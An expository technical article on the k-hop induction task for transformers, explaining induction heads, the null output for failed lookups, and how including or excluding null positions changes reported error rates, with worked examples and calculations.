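# Which token positions to score when testing a learned induction or multi-hop algorithm, and how null outputs change the error rate

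## Induction, repeated hops and positions that have no answer

An induction task tests whether a sequence model can look back through its input, find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report the symbol that came next. A multi-hop version repeats the lookup, starting each time from where the last one ended. Researchers use these tasks to study how transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, retrieve and combine information from their input. The tasks suit this purpose because anyone can work out the correct output by hand from a short rule. Many positions have no earlier occurrence to find, so the correct output there is a special symbol meaning "no answer". A model's error rate can change greatly depending on whether an evaluation counts those positions.

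### The induction head

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters), each with a numbered position. It is usually trained to predict the next token, which means that at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A text of a thousand tokens therefore yields about a thousand predictions, some easy, some hard and some impossible to make from the context alone.

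For each position, an attention head computes weights that sum to one over the positions it can read, and returns the weighted average of the vectors stored there. The weights depend on how well a "query" vector at the current position matches the "key" vector at each of those positions, so a head can learn to fetch information from a position with a particular property. A transformer stacks several layers of these heads. In the language models and k-hop models discussed here, a causal mask stops each position from reading later ones.

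An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the current token is "Ada", the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and stress that it holds for any A and B. The head therefore runs a small algorithm rather than looking up memorised word pairs.

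The mechanism takes two steps, in two different layers:

1. A "previous-token head" in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The position that holds "Lovelace" now also carries the information "preceded by Ada".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, uses the current token as its query and looks for a position whose "preceded by" information matches. It lands on "Lovelace", not on the earlier "Ada", and copies what it finds.

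In this literature, a circuit is a group of model components that together produce one identifiable behaviour, and these two heads are the standard example. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the same pair. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, use "induction head" for the pair, while Olsson and colleagues use it for the second head, as in the definition above.

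The first step is hard to skip. Muşat and colleagues point out that B and the second A share no information at the start, so the model has to write A's identity into B's position before a search for A can end at B. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) formalized this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They proved that for a one-layer transformer to solve the task, the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the input length. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows only logarithmically with input length.

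Papers also differ on what the head does when the current token has occurred several times before. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) describes a head that detects all earlier occurrences. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies a "statistical" induction head, which averages over all matches to estimate how often each token has followed the current one. The k-hop task uses only the most recent match. For a single lookup, this choice can change the answer but not which positions have one, because every version finds no match at a token's first appearance.

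### The k-hop induction task

The k-hop induction task repeats the lookup k times, each time starting from the position the last lookup reached. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, introduced it to study how many layers a transformer needs for a computation that looks sequential. For an input string $X$ of length $N$ over a finite alphabet, they first define where one lookup lands when it starts from position $i$:

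$$\mathrm{find}^1_X(i)=\max\bigl(\{0\}\cup\{\,j\le i : X_{j-1}=X_i\,\}\bigr)$$

Here $j-1$ is the place of an earlier occurrence of the current token and $j$ is the place just after it. The maximum selects the most recent such place. The extra 0 covers the case in which no $j$ qualifies. Repeated lookups are compositions of this function:

$$\mathrm{find}^k_X(i)=\mathrm{find}^1_X\bigl(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}_X(i)\bigr)\quad\text{for } k\ge 2$$

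and the output at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{hop}_k(X)_i=\begin{cases}X_{\mathrm{find}^k_X(i)} & \text{if } \mathrm{find}^k_X(i)\neq 0\\ \bot & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The null output, ⊥, is correct when any lookup in the chain finds no earlier occurrence. A failed lookup sends the chain to 0, where it stays, so the correct output is ⊥ however many hops remain. A position is applicable if every lookup succeeds, so that the correct output is an ordinary symbol, and null if the correct output is ⊥.

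Sanford and colleagues illustrate the task with the string baebcabebdea. The last token is the a at position 12. The previous a is at position 6 and is followed by b at position 7, so one hop gives b. The second hop starts from that b. The previous b is at position 4 and is followed by c at position 5, so two hops give c. The third hop starts from that c, but there is no earlier c in the string, so three hops give ⊥.

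The same procedure fills in the other eleven positions. Each entry below gives the correct output and, in brackets, the position it comes from.

| Position | Token | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 2 | a | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 3 | e | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 4 | b | a (2) | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 5 | c | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 6 | a | e (3) | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 7 | b | c (5) | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 8 | e | b (4) | a (2) | ⊥ |
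| 9 | b | e (8) | b (4) | a (2) |
| 10 | d | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 11 | e | b (9) | e (8) | b (4) |
| 12 | a | b (7) | c (5) | ⊥ |
| **Null positions** | | **5 of 12** | **8 of 12** | **10 of 12** |

A single lookup fails exactly where a letter first appears, so the string's five different letters confirm the count of five null positions at one hop. Further hops can only add null positions. At two hops, positions 4, 6 and 7 become null because their first lookup lands on a letter's first appearance. Positions 8 and 12 become null at three hops. A fourth hop would leave only position 11 with an answer, and a fifth would leave none.

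The one exception to this steady loss is a letter that occurs twice in a row. The lookup from the second copy finds the first copy just before it and returns the position it started from, so every later hop stays there and the position never becomes null. In their experiments, Sanford and colleagues drew random strings with no letter twice in a row, so every successful hop moves at least one place to the left.

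The null output is a convention, and some authors use a different one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, has the induction head output the current symbol when it finds no earlier occurrence. The string ACABDACDCA then maps to ACCBDBAADC, where the first, second, fourth and fifth letters are placeholders for failed lookups. At one hop, a reader can still identify these placeholders, because a successful lookup can return the current letter only if the string contains a doubled letter, and this one doesn't. With doubled letters or more hops, a placeholder and a real answer can look identical.

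*Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) restates the k-hop task for every position but assigns no output symbol when the lookup returns 0. It reports an error rate as low as 0.1 at one hop, on strings of length 100 over four letters. Such a string has at most four positions where a letter first appears, so the treatment of null positions could change the error rate by at most about four percentage points. With many hops, the omission would leave much of the correct output undefined.

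### Which positions to score

A model that has learned only to output ⊥ everywhere is right at 10 of the 12 positions in the example string at three hops. A model that follows both available chains correctly but puts an ordinary letter at every null position is right at 2 of 12. On the two applicable positions alone, the first model gets both wrong and the second gets both right. Which model has the lower error rate therefore depends on whether null positions are counted.

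Published work follows three designs.

There is a natural case for scoring **every position**, because the definition of $\mathrm{hop}_k$ assigns a correct output to all $N$ positions and noticing that a lookup has failed is part of the algorithm. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) scores every position except the end-of-string token on a task related to the one-hop task. At each position, the model predicts for each letter of the alphabet whether that letter has already followed the current one. At the third position of abac, the correct output is yes for b and no for every other letter. At a letter's first appearance, every correct output is no, so the task can express "nothing found" without a special symbol. The weakness of this design is that the score depends on how many null positions the test strings contain, and that number rises with k, as the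 table above shows.

In their experiments, Sanford and colleagues leave null positions out of the error because tasks with large k have a large fraction of null outputs, and counting these could make transformers look better than they are. The resulting score measures only the lookups, so it does not penalize a model for giving an answer where none exists. An evaluator can also choose data in which every scored position has an answer. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where every token in the second copy has an earlier occurrence.

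Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, define the task (as "p-hop") for the last token only. Their definition includes ⊥, but it is never the correct answer in their data. They choose the chain of hops first, spread it through a sequence of 256 letters and fill the gaps with other letters that leave the chain intact. Berni, Vullo and Kavuncu (2026), in *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers*, plant a valid chain of 32 hops in the same way. This gives each string one clear target, at the position with the most context, and random guessing among the four possible letters is right a quarter of the time. Scoring only one output per string helps explain why one study used 50,000 test strings and the other 262,000, while Sanford and colleagues used 100 for each k. Tests with planted chains also can't show whether the model recognises a missing answer. Without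 planting, the last position may have no answer, as in baebcabebdea, where it is null at three hops.

### Positions in the training loss

The positions scored in testing can differ from those scored in training. A loss mask determines which positions contribute to the training loss, whereas the causal mask limits what each position can read. The model still processes positions outside the loss mask, and later positions can still read them, but its outputs there don't affect the loss.

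Berni and colleagues label each training string (−1, …, −1, a*), where −1 marks a position that the training code ignores and a* is the correct final answer. Muşat and colleagues likewise compute the loss only at the last position, where the model must give the label of an item that has already appeared in a list of item–label pairs. Both studies score the same position in training and testing, and neither ever requires a null output. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* also uses the same positions for both, scoring every position except the end token.

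The positions scored in training can differ from those scored in the test. Sanford and colleagues state precisely which positions enter their test error, but for training they name only the cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the correct output) and mention no exclusion of null positions. By that description, their models had to learn to output ⊥, but the test did not score the positions where ⊥ was correct. The reverse mismatch would penalize a model more. If the training loss leaves out the null positions, the model is not trained to output ⊥, and a test that scores every position will count an error at nearly all of the null ones, however well the model performs the lookups.

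## Theory: why a model needs a null output and how attention can produce one

A training loss that covers null positions needs a correct output for each of them, and the lookup rule alone doesn't supply one. The rule is a partial function, meaning that it leaves some inputs, such as a token's first appearance, without an output. Assigning ⊥ to those inputs makes the function total, so every position of every string has exactly one correct output. Sanford and colleagues define the task this way in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, with input tokens from an alphabet Σ and outputs from Σ ∪ {⊥}. A model that reads strings over three letters therefore chooses among four outputs.

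An ordinary letter makes a poor default because it can pass for a real answer. Also, if a failed lookup returned an ordinary position, the next lookup would continue from a position that the chain never reached.

### Why attention cannot simply return nothing

A softmax attention head computes its weights from the scores $q_i\cdot k_j$, which measure how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$:

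$$\alpha_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'})}$$

The head's output is $\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so every weight is positive, and the weights sum to one. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a head can't signal "nothing matched" by giving every position a low score. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) uses the same positivity to prove that k heads in a single layer cannot solve the (k+1)-hop task. The proof multiplies through by the softmax denominators, which is valid only because they are all positive.

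In baebcabebdea, the d at position 10 is the first d, so the head has no earlier d to find. If it scores all ten readable positions equally, it returns an even blend of ten tokens. Four of them are b, so a later layer that picks the most common letter in the blend will output b.

The same problem arises in other forms of attention. *Fast attention mechanisms* replaces softmax with approximate nearest-neighbour search, in which a query retrieves only the keys close to it. By definition, the weights must sum to one, and any key beyond a set distance must get zero weight. No weights can meet both conditions when every key lies beyond that distance. The accompanying algorithm averages the retrieved values, so it divides zero by zero when it retrieves none. An implementer has to add a rule for this case, such as returning the zero vector.

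### A start token with a score in between

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford and colleagues produce a null output by adding a start token at position 0, with a key that scores below any match and above any non-match. The head attends to a match if one exists. Otherwise it attends to the start token and reads a value that stands for failure.

The simplest example in the paper is a head that passes messages between positions. A position that holds a message for the reader scores 1, a position that doesn't scores at most 1/2, and the start token scores 3/4. Since the start token's value vector is zero, a reader with no messages receives zero.

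Induction also requires the head to choose the latest match when there are several. Sanford and colleagues call this head lastOccurrence. The previous-token head in the first layer gives each position $j$ the letter $X_{j-1}$, so the second-layer head at position $i$ must find the largest $j$ for which $X_{j-1}=X_i$.

The construction places queries and keys on a circle. Each point's angle encodes a letter and a position, and the score is the cosine of the angle between query and key. Each letter has its own stretch of the circle, and each further position moves the point one small step along it. A key that matches the query's letter lies in the same stretch as the query, so its score depends only on how far back it is, and the latest match scores highest.

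The constants printed in the proof need a correction. They put neighbouring letters $N$ steps apart on a circle of $N|\Sigma|$ steps, where $N$ is the string length and $|\Sigma|$ the number of letters. The stretches then overlap. With $N=10$ and four letters, a key for the neighbouring letter nine positions back can sit one step from the query and score 0.99, while a true match five positions back scores 0.71. Doubling the spacing removes the overlap and leaves the result intact. With letters numbered from 0, let

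$$\theta(a,j)=\frac{2\pi(2Na+j)}{2N|\Sigma|}$$

and set

$$q_i=\bigl(\cos\theta(X_i,i),\ \sin\theta(X_i,i),\ 1\bigr)$$

$$k_j=\bigl(\cos\theta(X_{j-1},j),\ \sin\theta(X_{j-1},j),\ 0\bigr)$$

$$k_0=\bigl(0,\ 0,\ \cos(\pi/|\Sigma|)\bigr)$$

The third coordinate gives the start token the same score for every query, equal to the score of a key exactly $N$ steps away. Matches are at most $N-1$ steps from the query and non-matches are at least $N+1$, so the start token's score always falls between theirs.

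In baebcabebdea, with twelve positions and five letters, the circle has 120 steps of three degrees each. The table shows the leading candidates for one applicable position and one null position. (Position 1 has no preceding letter, so its key can be zero.)

| Query | Candidate | Steps away | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 12 (a) | Position 7, preceded by a | 5 | 0.97 |
| | Position 3, preceded by a | 9 | 0.89 |
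| | Start token | 12 | 0.81 |
| | Best non-match: position 2, preceded by b | 14 | 0.74 |
| Position 10 (d) | Start token | 12 | 0.81 |
| | Best non-match: position 4, preceded by e | 18 | 0.59 |

The scores are in the right order but too close for softmax to separate. Position 7 would get only 1.08 times the weight of position 3. Multiplying every query by 100 raises that ratio to about 1,800. Sanford and colleagues prove more generally that if the best score always beats the rest by some margin, a large enough multiplier makes the softmax output equal, after rounding, to that of a head that reads only the highest-scoring position. The required multiplier grows as the margin shrinks. Here the smallest possible margin is only 0.0014, between matches zero and one step away, where the cosine is almost flat. The margin falls roughly as $1/(N^2|\Sigma|^2)$, and a number of bits proportional to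 $\log(N|\Sigma|)$ is enough to represent it.

The head copies the pair $(j, X_j)$ from position $j$, where $j$ is the position the lookup landed on and $X_j$ is the token there. From the start token, it copies the zero vector. A transformer layer adds each head's output to what the position already holds, so a head that copies zero leaves the position unchanged. Real positions are numbered from 1, so a zero in the slot for $j$ can only mean that the lookup failed, and the model's final step turns it into ⊥.

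Sanford and colleagues include the start token for simplicity and believe their arguments would work without it. One alternative is to check for a match after attending. The head copies information from the highest-scoring position, including the letter that precedes it, and the model compares that letter with the current token. If the two differ, the highest-scoring position was not a match, and the output is ⊥. This works without a start token as long as a single position always scores highest.

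### How one failed hop makes every later hop null

After the second layer, every position holds a record of the position its first lookup found, or 0 if the lookup failed. In each later layer, every position attends to the position in its record and reads the record there, rather than searching for letters again. This doubles the number of hops covered, so two layers cover one hop, three cover two and four cover four. The required depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of hops, k.

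Under this scheme most positions learn of a failure from another position's record. In the example string, the records after two hops are 2 at position 8, 4 at position 9, 8 at position 11 and 5 at position 12. All other positions hold 0. To get four hops, each of these four positions reads the two-hop record at the place it points to:

- Position 8 reads the record at position 2, which is 0.
- Position 9 reads the record at position 4, which is 0.
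- Position 11 reads the record at position 8, which is 2, and so outputs the a at position 2.
- Position 12 reads the record at position 5, which is 0.

A position that already holds 0 does no further reading and keeps it.

Applicable positions never read a record of failure, so their outputs don't depend on the model's ability to detect it. Suppose someone deletes the start token from the construction and adds no check in its place. Every match still outscores every non-match, so every applicable position still gets the right output for any number of hops. At null positions, the head now attends to the best non-match. For example, position 10 copies from position 4 and outputs b. The altered model never outputs ⊥, so it is wrong at every null position. A test confined to applicable positions would give both models a perfect score.

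### Noticing a new token is easier than finding what followed an old one

Conversely, at one hop, a model can get every null position right without being able to do the lookup. A head can search for the earliest position holding the current token, and it always finds one because the current position matches itself. If the earliest match is the current position, the token is new and the output is ⊥. One layer with one head is enough. For a fixed alphabet, the embedding dimension can stay constant, and the precision needs to grow only logarithmically with the length of the string.

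The one-layer impossibility result concerns the applicable positions. Sanford and colleagues prove it with strings of the form $e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 \dots e_k f_k\,?$, in which each $f$ is 0 or 1, exactly one $e$ is a question mark, and the other $e$'s are 0. The correct final output is the bit that follows the earlier question mark. A small one-layer model can't carry enough information about all the bits to report whichever one follows that question mark. The final position always has an answer in these strings, so the same proof would work if the task had no ⊥.

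*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven formal theories of what transformers can compute. One of them, C-RASP, is a small programming language that moves information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions have some property. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot express the induction task even for one hop, because it cannot use the current token to choose where to read. Counting is enough to identify the null positions at one hop, though. A program can count the occurrences so far of each letter in a fixed alphabet, and the correct output is ⊥ exactly when the count for the current letter is 1.

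This shortcut stops working at two hops. Whether position 12 of the example has a two-hop answer depends on whether the b at position 7 has occurred before, and a model has to perform the first lookup to find position 7. From the second hop on, some null positions therefore test the lookup as well as the recognition of failure, but first appearances still test only the recognition of failure.

The second theory covers transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads exactly one position. With a causal mask, these recognise precisely the star-free languages, the class that first-order logic can describe using only letters and their order. Altabaa and colleagues prove that this class contains the k-hop task for any fixed k and fixed alphabet. In such a logic the null case comes almost free, since it is the negation of a formula that the task needs anyway. Write $E_1(i,j)$ for "one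 lookup from $i$ lands on $j$":

$$E_1(i,j):\quad j\le i,\quad X_{j-1}=X_i,\quad\text{and no } j' \text{ with } j<j'\le i \text{ has } X_{j'-1}=X_i$$

A chain of k lookups passes through some intermediate position $m$, and the output is ⊥ when the chain has no endpoint:

$$E_k(i,j)=\exists m\,\bigl(E_{k-1}(i,m)\wedge E_1(m,j)\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{hop}_k(X)_i=\bot\iff\neg\exists j\,E_k(i,j)$$

Neither formula includes a start token. The task definition specifies when ⊥ is correct, but not how a network produces it.

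### Where trained heads look when nothing matches

The start-token construction resembles a pattern in language models trained on ordinary text, which often contain heads that put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. A trained induction head might therefore use the first token as its "no match" state, but heavy weight there is weak evidence by itself. In the construction, the weight moves to the first token only when no match exists, and the value copied from there adds nothing to the position. An experimenter could check both conditions by comparing the same head on matched strings with and without an earlier occurrence, and by measuring the size of the vector the head copies. A further test would block the path to the first token. If the head works as constructed, this should turn correct null outputs into false answers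 while outputs at applicable positions stay correct. A model that checks after reading could output ⊥ perfectly without showing a sink.

The k-hop experiments give some support for the lookup half of the construction. In a trained six-layer model, Sanford and colleagues found a second-layer head whose attention almost exactly matches the correct first lookup. Each input string begins with the number of hops to make. That number is not part of the string to search, so a trained head could use it as a start token. It is unknown whether any head does so, because their measure of agreement has no target at null positions.

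The measure compares a head's attention matrix $B$ with an ideal matrix $A$, which has a 1 where the lookup should land and only zeros for a position whose lookup fails:

$$\langle A,B\rangle=\frac{\lVert A\odot B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

$\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Attention at null positions adds nothing to the numerator but enlarges $\lVert B\rVert_F$. Let π, the null fraction, be the share of all positions that are null for the lookup. A head that performs every possible lookup perfectly, and otherwise puts all its weight on a single default position, scores $\sqrt{1-\pi}$, which is 0.5 if three quarters of the positions are null. A head that does the same lookups but spreads its weight thinly when nothing matches scores close to 1. The measure therefore lowers the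 score for the behaviour that the construction prescribes, and a middling score may reflect a clean default as easily as a poor lookup.

Theory shows that a transformer of modest size can compute ⊥ at every null position and the right letter everywhere else, but not whether training will find such a transformer. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of difficulty held up much better in their experiments than predictions of ease, which usually rest on a hand-built solution. Their four-layer models learned one hop at every length tested, up to 256, but learned two hops only at the shortest length, 8, and three hops at none. Sanford and colleagues had more success, training six-layer models that learned chains of up to 16 hops. Their test error excludes null positions, so these results show that training can find the lookups, but not how well the models learned to output ⊥.

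## Calculation: how the choice of positions changes the error rate

An error rate over every position is a weighted average of two others: one for the positions that have an answer and one for the positions that don't. Suppose a test contains $N$ positions, of which $N_0$ are null and $N_A$ are applicable, and the model makes $W_0$ mistakes at the null positions and $W_A$ at the applicable ones. Then

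$$E=\frac{W_0+W_A}{N}=\frac{N_0}{N}\cdot\frac{W_0}{N_0}+\frac{N_A}{N}\cdot\frac{W_A}{N_A}=\pi e_0+(1-\pi)e_A$$

Here $E$ is the all-position error, π is the null fraction, $e_0$ is the null-position error and $e_A$ is the applicable-position error. Subtracting $e_A$ from both sides gives the effect of including the null positions:

$$E-e_A=\pi\,(e_0-e_A)$$

If the model makes mistakes less often at null positions than at applicable ones, the all-position error is lower than the applicable-position error. If it makes mistakes more often at null positions, the all-position error is higher. The null fraction affects the size of this gap but not its direction.

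When a paper reports only an all-position error, a reader can also use the equation to find the possible range of the applicable-position error. If the reported error is 10% and 4% of positions are null, the applicable-position error must lie between 6.2% and 10.4%, so the choice of positions hardly matters. If 49.5% are null, it could be anywhere from 0 to 19.8%.

The identity is exact only when every position in the test set counts equally. Sanford and colleagues instead compute the error rate over each string's applicable positions, then average these rates over strings, so a string with few applicable positions counts as much as a string with many. For example, if one string has 9 mistakes at 90 applicable positions and another has 5 mistakes at 10, the pooled error is 14% but the average over strings is 30%.

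### Missed answers, wrong symbols and false answers

A model can fail at an applicable position by outputting ⊥, which is a missed answer, or by outputting the wrong ordinary symbol. Let $m$ and $w$ be the shares of applicable positions with each mistake, so that $e_A=m+w$. At a null position the only possible mistake is a false answer, an ordinary symbol where ⊥ is correct. The full decomposition is therefore

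$$E=\pi e_0+(1-\pi)(m+w)$$

A model that outputs ⊥ more readily gives fewer false answers but misses more real ones. To minimize the all-position error, a model should output ⊥ whenever ⊥ is more probable than any single letter. For example, it should output ⊥ if it assigns ⊥ a probability of 40% and its best letter 30%.

Under applicable-position scoring, outputting ⊥ is always an error, because ⊥ is never correct at a scored position. Suppose a model outputs ⊥ at 10% of the scored positions, and an evaluator blocks ⊥ and takes the model's highest-scoring letter instead. If only a quarter of those letters are correct, the applicable-position error still falls by 2.5 percentage points, although the model's lookups are no better.

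### How many positions are null in a random string

The null fraction depends on the number of hops, the length of the string and the size of the alphabet. A short calculation gives this fraction for the test strings that Sanford and colleagues used, each of which has 99 letters from an alphabet of four. The first letter is random, and each later letter is equally likely to be any of the three that differ from the one before it.

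In a lookup that starts from position $i$, the letter at $i-1$ can't match, because neighbouring letters differ. The letter at $i-2$ matches with probability 1/3, since it is equally likely to be any of the three letters that differ from the one at $i-1$, and the letter at $i$ is one of those three. If it doesn't match, the letter at $i-3$ matches with probability 1/3 for the same reason, and so on towards the start.

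When the search finds a match at position $j$, the lookup lands on $j+1$. The next lookup starts there, and the first position that could match is $j-1$. That is the next unexamined position, so its letter is independent of how far the earlier lookup went. A chain of hops is therefore one continuous scan to the left, in which every position from $i-2$ down to 1 is a trial with a 1/3 chance of success. Each hop uses one success and moves back one place plus one more for every failed trial, for an average of three places.

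A position is null exactly when its scan reaches the start of the string with fewer than $k$ successes. For $i\ge 2$,

$$\Pr(\text{position } i \text{ is null})=\sum_{r=0}^{k-1}\binom{i-2}{r}\left(\frac13\right)^{r}\left(\frac23\right)^{i-2-r}$$

A published figure provides a check. Altabaa and colleagues generate strings by the same rule and score only the last position. From 200,000 samples per setting, they estimate that this position is null with probability 0.68 for three hops and strings of length 8. By the formula, the scan has six trials and fails if it has zero, one or two successes:

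$$\frac{64+192+240}{729}=\frac{496}{729}\approx 0.680$$

The null fractions below come from this formula, not from published measurements. Position 1 is always null. Any other position $i$ is null if the chain needs at least $i-1$ trials to collect its $k$ successes. Adding up those probabilities over all positions gives the average number of trials needed, which is $3k$, provided that the string is long enough for chains from its far end to succeed almost always. The expected number of null positions is therefore about $1+3k$, and

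$$\pi\approx\frac{1+3k}{99}$$

| Hops | Positions that are always null | Expected null positions | Null fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1–3 | 7 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 1–5 | 13 | 13.1% |
| 8 | 1–9 | 25 | 25.3% |
| 16 | 1–17 | 49 | 49.5% |

The first row is easy to check, because a single lookup fails exactly where each of the four letters first appears. Even at 16 hops, the approximation is off by less than 0.01 positions.

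With $s$ letters instead of four, each trial succeeds with probability $1/(s-1)$, and the expected number of null positions is about $1+k(s-1)$. Doubling the alphabet to eight letters raises the null fraction at four hops from 13% to 29%. All-position errors for the same number of hops are therefore not comparable if the alphabet sizes or string lengths differ.

### Null positions cluster at the start

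Every hop moves at least one place to the left, so the output is always null at the first $k+1$ positions. Null outputs are rare near the end of a long string. At 16 hops, the probability of a null output is 53% at position 48 and 49% at position 49. A rule that ignores the letters, outputting ⊥ through position 48 and predicting an answer after that, correctly identifies whether an answer exists about 92% of the time.

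A trained model could use such a rule, which needs only a token's position and the number of hops. In the models of Sanford and colleagues, an absolute positional encoding marks each token's place in the input, and the input begins with the number of hops.

Suppose a model follows this rule and outputs the same letter at every position after 48. It performs no lookups, yet it is right at 91% of the null positions. When it outputs the letter at a position that has an answer, it is right a quarter of the time. Its error rate is therefore about 43% over all positions and about 77% over applicable positions. Correct null outputs are thus weak evidence that a model can follow the chain.

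They are stronger evidence where position alone is a poor predictor of whether the output is null. At 16 hops, the probability of a null output is between 25% and 75% only from about position 43 to position 56. A model that accurately distinguishes null from applicable positions in that range must be using the letters.

Correct nulls combined with guessing may explain some published scores. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) trained models on k-hop strings of about the same length, with a correct output at every position. Attention-only models with frozen random internal weights had accuracies of 29.4%, 30.5%, 32.6% and 35.2% for one to four hops. Liu and colleagues compare these with 20% for random guessing among five outputs. A model that recognised every null position and guessed among the four letters elsewhere would score 28.0%, 30.3%, 32.6% and 34.8%. The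 close match suggests that the accuracies include null positions and that these models had learned little about the lookups.

Because of this clustering, scoring only the last position also affects long and short strings very differently. In a 99-letter string at 16 hops, almost half of all positions are null, but the last one is null in fewer than one in a thousand strings. Even for the 32-hop task of Berni and colleagues, which uses 256-letter strings, fewer than one in a trillion random strings without doubled letters would lack an answer at the last position, so there would be no need to plant one.

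Planting matters much more in short strings. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) uses four hops, four letters and strings of length 12, and also guarantees an answer. Without that guarantee, the output at the last position would be null in 56% of random strings of the same length with no doubled letters.

### Two models that each do half the task

A model that outputs ⊥ everywhere has a null-position error of 0% and an applicable-position error of 100% at every number of hops. Its all-position error is $1-\pi$, which falls from 96% at one hop to 50.5% at 16 hops. All-position scoring therefore makes the model seem to improve as the task gets harder, even though its output never changes.

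The opposite model performs every lookup correctly but never outputs ⊥, like the hand-built transformer without its start token. Its applicable-position error is 0, and its all-position error equals π, which is 4% at one hop and 49.5% at 16 hops.

At 16 hops, the all-position error differs by only one percentage point between a model that performs every lookup but never outputs ⊥ and a model that performs no lookups and always outputs ⊥. The applicable-position error $e_A$ is 0 for the first and 100% for the second. The pair $(e_A,e_0)$ also distinguishes both from a model that solves the whole task. It is (0, 100%) for the first model, (100%, 0) for the second and (0, 0) for the complete solution.

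A model can still use shortcuts when only applicable positions are scored. At one hop, a model that copies the letter just before the current one is right at about half of these positions. With probability 1/3, the match is two places back, so the lookup lands on that letter. The other correct answers occur when the lookup lands further back on another copy of the same letter.

At two hops, copying the current letter works equally well. The first lookup lands just after an earlier copy of the current letter, so the second lookup starts with that letter just before it. By the same argument, the second lookup returns that letter half the time. Copying can therefore give an applicable-position error of 50% at one or two hops without any search for a match, whereas random guessing would give 75%.

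### How two models can change places

The choice of positions can also reverse the order of two models that are both reasonably good. Suppose model X has an applicable-position error of 20% and never gives a false answer. Model Y has an applicable-position error of only 10% but gives a false answer at 30% of the null positions. At 16 hops, with π = 0.495, their all-position errors are

$$E_X=0.505\times 0.20+0.495\times 0=10.1\%$$

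$$E_Y=0.505\times 0.10+0.495\times 0.30=19.9\%$$

Y makes half as many mistakes as X where an answer exists and about twice as many overall. The ranking depends on the null fraction even if neither model's two error rates change. X has the lower all-position error when

$$\pi\times 0.30>(1-\pi)\times 0.10$$

which holds when π is above 25%. That is almost exactly the null fraction at eight hops. The table applies the same two error rates at different numbers of hops, for X, Y and the two extreme models.

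| Model | $e_A$ | $e_0$ | $E$ at 4 hops | $E$ at 8 hops | $E$ at 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 0% | 17.4% | 14.9% | 10.1% |
| Y | 10% | 30% | 12.6% | 15.1% | 19.9% |
| Always outputs ⊥ | 100% | 0% | 86.9% | 74.7% | 50.5% |
| Perfect lookups, never outputs ⊥ | 0% | 100% | 13.1% | 25.3% | 49.5% |

The table holds the error rates fixed as the number of hops grows to isolate the effect of the null fraction, although real models would usually become less accurate. X appears to improve with more hops and Y appears to get worse only because the mix of positions changes.

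Both rankings are correct. Y is better at following chains that exist, and X is better at the whole task on strings with many missing answers. A researcher needs the first comparison to test whether a transformer has learned repeated lookup, and the second to test whether it computes $\mathrm{hop}_k$ as defined.

### When positions without an answer are the harder ones

Ordinary next-token prediction has no null output. When the current token has not occurred earlier, the correct prediction is still the token that comes next, which induction can't predict. The error at these null positions then approaches 100%, so including them inflates the error rate even for a model that performs induction perfectly.

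The standard test for induction heads, a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy, is an extreme case. Suppose the block has 128 different tokens, which gives 256 tokens and 255 next-token predictions. Every token in the first copy is new, so induction can't help with the 128 predictions made there. The last of these is the prediction of the copy's first token, because the token at the end of the block has not occurred before either. Induction gives the right answer for the other 127. With a vocabulary so large that lucky guesses are negligible,

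$$E=\frac{128}{255}\times 1+\frac{127}{255}\times 0\approx 50.2\%$$

A perfect induction model therefore gets half the tokens wrong if the test scores every token, but none wrong if the test scores only the positions where induction applies.

The same effect appears in the training loss. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) uses this test with a vocabulary for which a uniform guess has a loss of 10.8, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. If a model guessed uniformly on a 128-token block and then predicted every token of its copy perfectly except the first, its average loss over both would be about 5.4, which would make the model look mediocre. The paper avoids this problem by measuring the loss only on the copy.

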